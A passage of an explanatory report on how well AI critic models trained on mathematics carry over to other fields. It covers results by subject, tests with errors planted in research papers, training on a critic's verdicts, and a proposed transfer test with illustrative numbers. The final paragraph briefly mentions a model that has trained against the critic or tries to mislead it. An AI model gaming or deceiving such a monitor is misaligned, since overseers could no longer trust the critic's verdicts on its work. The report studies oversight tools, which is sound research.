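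| Subject | Gain in accuracy with the best mathematics critic (points) |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.8 |
| Physics | 2.9 |
| Chemistry | 2.0 |
| Psychology | 0.7 |
| Law | 0.4 |
| Philosophy | 0.3 |
| History | 0.2 |

One question is worth about 0.7 points, so the gains in law, philosophy and history are each less than one question. The decline was less regular with a second mathematics critic, which helped more in physics (3.3 points) than in mathematics (1.7) and added 1.3 points in law.

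The training data explains part of the weakness. The researchers trained one critic on mathematics and another on the same amount of material from all the subjects. The second critic did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it. The second critic's labels came from a larger Llama model that had access to the right answers, and about a quarter of the labelled solutions appeared to have wrong labels when checked by hand.

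Some skills carry over between fields. *CritICL* (2026) gives a model critiques of typical mistakes to help it answer new questions. On mathematics problems, accuracy averaged 59.7% with critiques from mathematics and 58.4% with critiques from science. The paper attributes this to a mix of mistakes that fields share, such as skipped steps and missing constraints, and mistakes specific to each field, such as misapplied formulas. In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a critic trained mainly on mathematics also improved on science questions, though a version trained on science did better on them.

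The best design for a critic may change with the field too. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, compared critics that check every step with critics that judge the whole solution. On mathematics, step-by-step checking worked better, as earlier research had found. Across 14 subjects, the most reliable critic wrote out its reasoning and then gave a single verdict on the whole solution, while its step-by-step version was no longer competitive.

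Lee and colleagues blame long solutions and noisy labels. If a critic wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps, it will reject a sound solution with 40 steps 55% of the time (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). It will also reject a solution in which a mistake is later corrected. People labelled the steps in the mathematics data, but a language model labelled them in the other subjects, so the comparison is confounded.

A critic's success also varies within mathematics. *RealCritic* (2025) tested whether models could criticise and correct wrong solutions. Llama 3.1 70B succeeded on 85% of grade-school problems, 19% of Olympiad problems and 22% of graduate-level science questions. Its success differed more between the two levels of mathematics than between Olympiad problems and science, so a critic's record in mathematics predicts little unless the difficulty is also specified.

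*ContextPRM* (2025) trains a critic to judge whether each step fits with the ones before it, instead of whether the step is correct, so that the critic generalizes better. This raised accuracy outside mathematics, but the method could still work poorly for oversight, because a false argument can be consistent from step to step.

### Errors planted in research papers

Tests on research papers come closer to the work people want critics to do. *FLAWS* uses 713 altered versions of papers accepted at ICML 2025. In each, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 had inserted an error that undermines one of the paper's main claims. Five models then ranked the passages most likely to contain an error. GPT-5's top three passages included the inserted error in 19% of the papers, and its top ten in 39%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 16% and 20%.

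A reader who checked the ten passages per paper that GPT-5 recommended would still miss about six in ten errors. Critics found roughly 60% of the known errors in mathematics preprints, but that figure comes from different models and methods and covers only errors that somebody had already noticed, so the difference can't be attributed to the subject.

Litvak's test, which used ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors, shows more about the kinds of error that critics miss. Each system caught between 30 and 71 of them. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but combining different general-purpose models raised the total to 91, and adding two commercial review tools raised it to 93.

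The tools had different strengths. Refine.ink, which costs about $50 a paper, was among the best at finding flaws in study design, statistical mistakes and contradictions, but among the weakest at finding unsupported claims about causes, incomplete reporting and findings that might not apply to other people. It caught 57 errors overall, fewer than several general-purpose models that cost less than a dollar a paper, but it found some that they missed. Litvak gives no full breakdown by error type for the other systems.

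All the systems struggled with omissions, and there were seven that none of them caught. In one paper, Litvak removed the authors' account of preregistration (publishing a study plan before collecting data) and their assurance that they had reported every measure and every excluded participant. Without these statements, readers can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the one that worked. No system pointed out the missing statements, though a careful reviewer would ask about them.

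Leaving a condition out of a theorem usually creates an error that a critic can detect. For example, Bhargava's theorem is false without the condition n ≥ 3, as trying n = 2 shows. But a psychology paper that omits its preregistration statement may not contain any false sentences. A critic that has learned to look for false steps would then find nothing wrong. To notice the omission, it needs to know what a complete paper would include.

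Litvak's best score of 71% is close to the 71.6% he cites from a separate test across eight subject areas. This is weak evidence that performance is stable across fields, because the score depends heavily on how hard the testers make the errors to find.

### Training on a critic's verdicts

Training a model on a critic's verdicts may improve its performance on mathematics but harm it elsewhere. Lin (2026), in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, had a Gemini model score four answers that a smaller model wrote to each question, then trained the smaller model towards the highest-scoring answer and away from the lowest. On MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with images, this raised the smaller model's accuracy on new questions from 65% to 73%.

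Lin then used the same two models and procedure on MMMU, a test with images that covers 30 subjects. Accuracy rose by 3.8 points on the questions used for training but fell by 0.8 points on 200 new ones. That fall is only about two questions and could be chance. Averaged over six pairings of critic and smaller model, accuracy rose by 3.5 points on the training questions, which alone would suggest that the critic was helping, but fell by 1.4 points on new ones.

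The critic caused only part of this. Even when Lin trained on the correct verdicts instead, accuracy on new MMMU questions rose by just 0.8 points. The critic's mistakes lowered accuracy by about 2.2 points. Lin also measured whether the critic's verdicts changed the smaller model in the same direction as correct verdicts would have. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means an unrelated one, the result was 0.76 on MathVista and 0.29 on MMMU.

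Lin kept only the answers that the critic endorsed with a score of at least 0.9. This turned the average loss of 1.4 points on new questions into a gain of 1.0. It probably works because confident endorsements are more often right, but users need correct answers from the new field to check whether this holds there.

### A test of transfer, step by step

A direct test would measure one critic on mathematics and then on other fields, with nothing changed in between. It could run as follows.

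1. Testers fix the critic on mathematics. They record the model version, instructions, tools and number of readings, and set the threshold using sound proofs from outside the test.
2. They choose the other fields and rank them by distance from mathematics before they see any results. Software could come first, then experiments that another team is about to repeat, then forecasts of public events.
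3. They write down what will count as flawed in each field and when they will stop waiting for the truth.
4. The critic judges every item before the truth exists or becomes public. The testers store its verdicts and reasons with the date.
5. When the truth arrives, they label the items the critic passed as carefully as those it rejected, or at least a random sample of them.
6. They compute the catch rate and the false-rejection rate in each field and compare both with the rates in mathematics.
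7. Before opening the results for the next field, they predict them from the previous ones.

The last step tests the claim people would rely on, that a critic's record in mathematics predicts its performance elsewhere. The claim holds only if someone can use the record to forecast that performance correctly.

Each field needs its own definition of a flaw. For software, an item could be a change to a program, counted as flawed if developers trace a bug to it within a year. Bugs that nobody reports would make some flawed changes look sound. A failed repetition of an experiment could mean that either study was faulty, so several teams should repeat each experiment.

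Forecasts are the hardest to label. Suppose a forecaster argues carefully that an event has an 80% chance. Even if that estimate is right, the event won't happen one time in five, and a critic that rightly approved the argument would then appear to have missed a flaw. Testers can reduce this problem by also asking the critic for a probability and comparing its Brier score with the forecaster's.

The results would be easier to interpret if experts judged the same items without the critic, which would show whether a field is harder for everyone or only for the critic. Testing several critics would also help, because one critic's scores show how much its performance drops in a new field but not whether the best critic on proofs is still the best there.

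### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Testers collect 200 flawed and 200 sound items in each field. The last column shows the share of the critic's rejections that would be correct in ordinary use if 10% of items were flawed.

| Field | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | Difference (points) | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs | 60% | 5% | 55 | 57% |
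| Software changes | 52% | 8% | 44 | 42% |
| Repeated experiments | 35% | 18% | 17 | 18% |
| Forecasts | 25% | 22% | 3 | 11% |

A critic that rejected items at random would, on average, reject the same share of flawed and sound ones. With 200 items of each kind, chance can move the difference between the two rates by about eight points either way, so the 3-point difference for forecasts is no evidence that the critic can tell good forecasts from bad ones. If 10% of all items were flawed, 11% of the critic's rejections would be right, compared with 10% for random rejection.

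On software the critic has lost some ability but is still useful. Its drop on experiments is more serious because the false-rejection rate has more than tripled. Testers could reset the threshold to bring that rate back to 5% and see how many flawed experiments the critic still catches. If it still catches a good share, the threshold was the main problem. People who use the critic on work whose correctness is never established can't make this correction, because they have no labels for setting the threshold.

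If the testers had looked only at proofs and software, they might have expected the difference to fall by about 11 points from each field to the next and predicted 33 points for experiments. The actual difference was 17 points, so they should not assume that the trend continues in fields they can't test.

### What a good result would justify

If the catch rate stayed above 50% and the false-rejection rate below 8% in all four fields, people in a field where the right answer is never confirmed would have a reason to spend expert time on the critic's objections. They should plan with the worst rates from the test instead of the average.

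A critic's catch rate and false-rejection rate in mathematics could be used to estimate how much of a large body of work in another field is flawed, but only if both rates stay the same there. If a critic catches 60% of flawed items, wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones and rejects 16% of everything it reads, then about 20% of the items are flawed, because 0.6 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 16%. But if the false-rejection rate had risen to 16% in the new field, the critic would reject 16% of the items even if none were flawed. Someone would have to judge the critic's objections independently to tell the two cases apart.

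A good result would be less informative about any single item that the critic passed, because the chance that the item is flawed also depends on how common flaws are. If the critic catches 60% of flawed items and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones, a passed item has a 4.5% chance of being flawed when 10% of all items are flawed, and a 30% chance when half of them are.

Four fields are also very few. If an untested field were like a random draw from the same pool as the tested ones, the critic would have a one in five chance of doing worse there than in all four. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 19 tested fields. Even this estimate is optimistic, because a field where the truth never becomes known isn't a random draw. In every tested field, errors eventually become known, and critics may be worst at finding the kind that don't.

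In a safety assessment of an AI system, the result would apply most directly to the parts that resemble the tested fields, such as the experiment code and statistics. It would give much weaker support for relying on the critic's view of whether the experiments show that the system is safe. It would also apply only to authors like those in the test, not to a model that had trained against the critic or was trying to mislead it.
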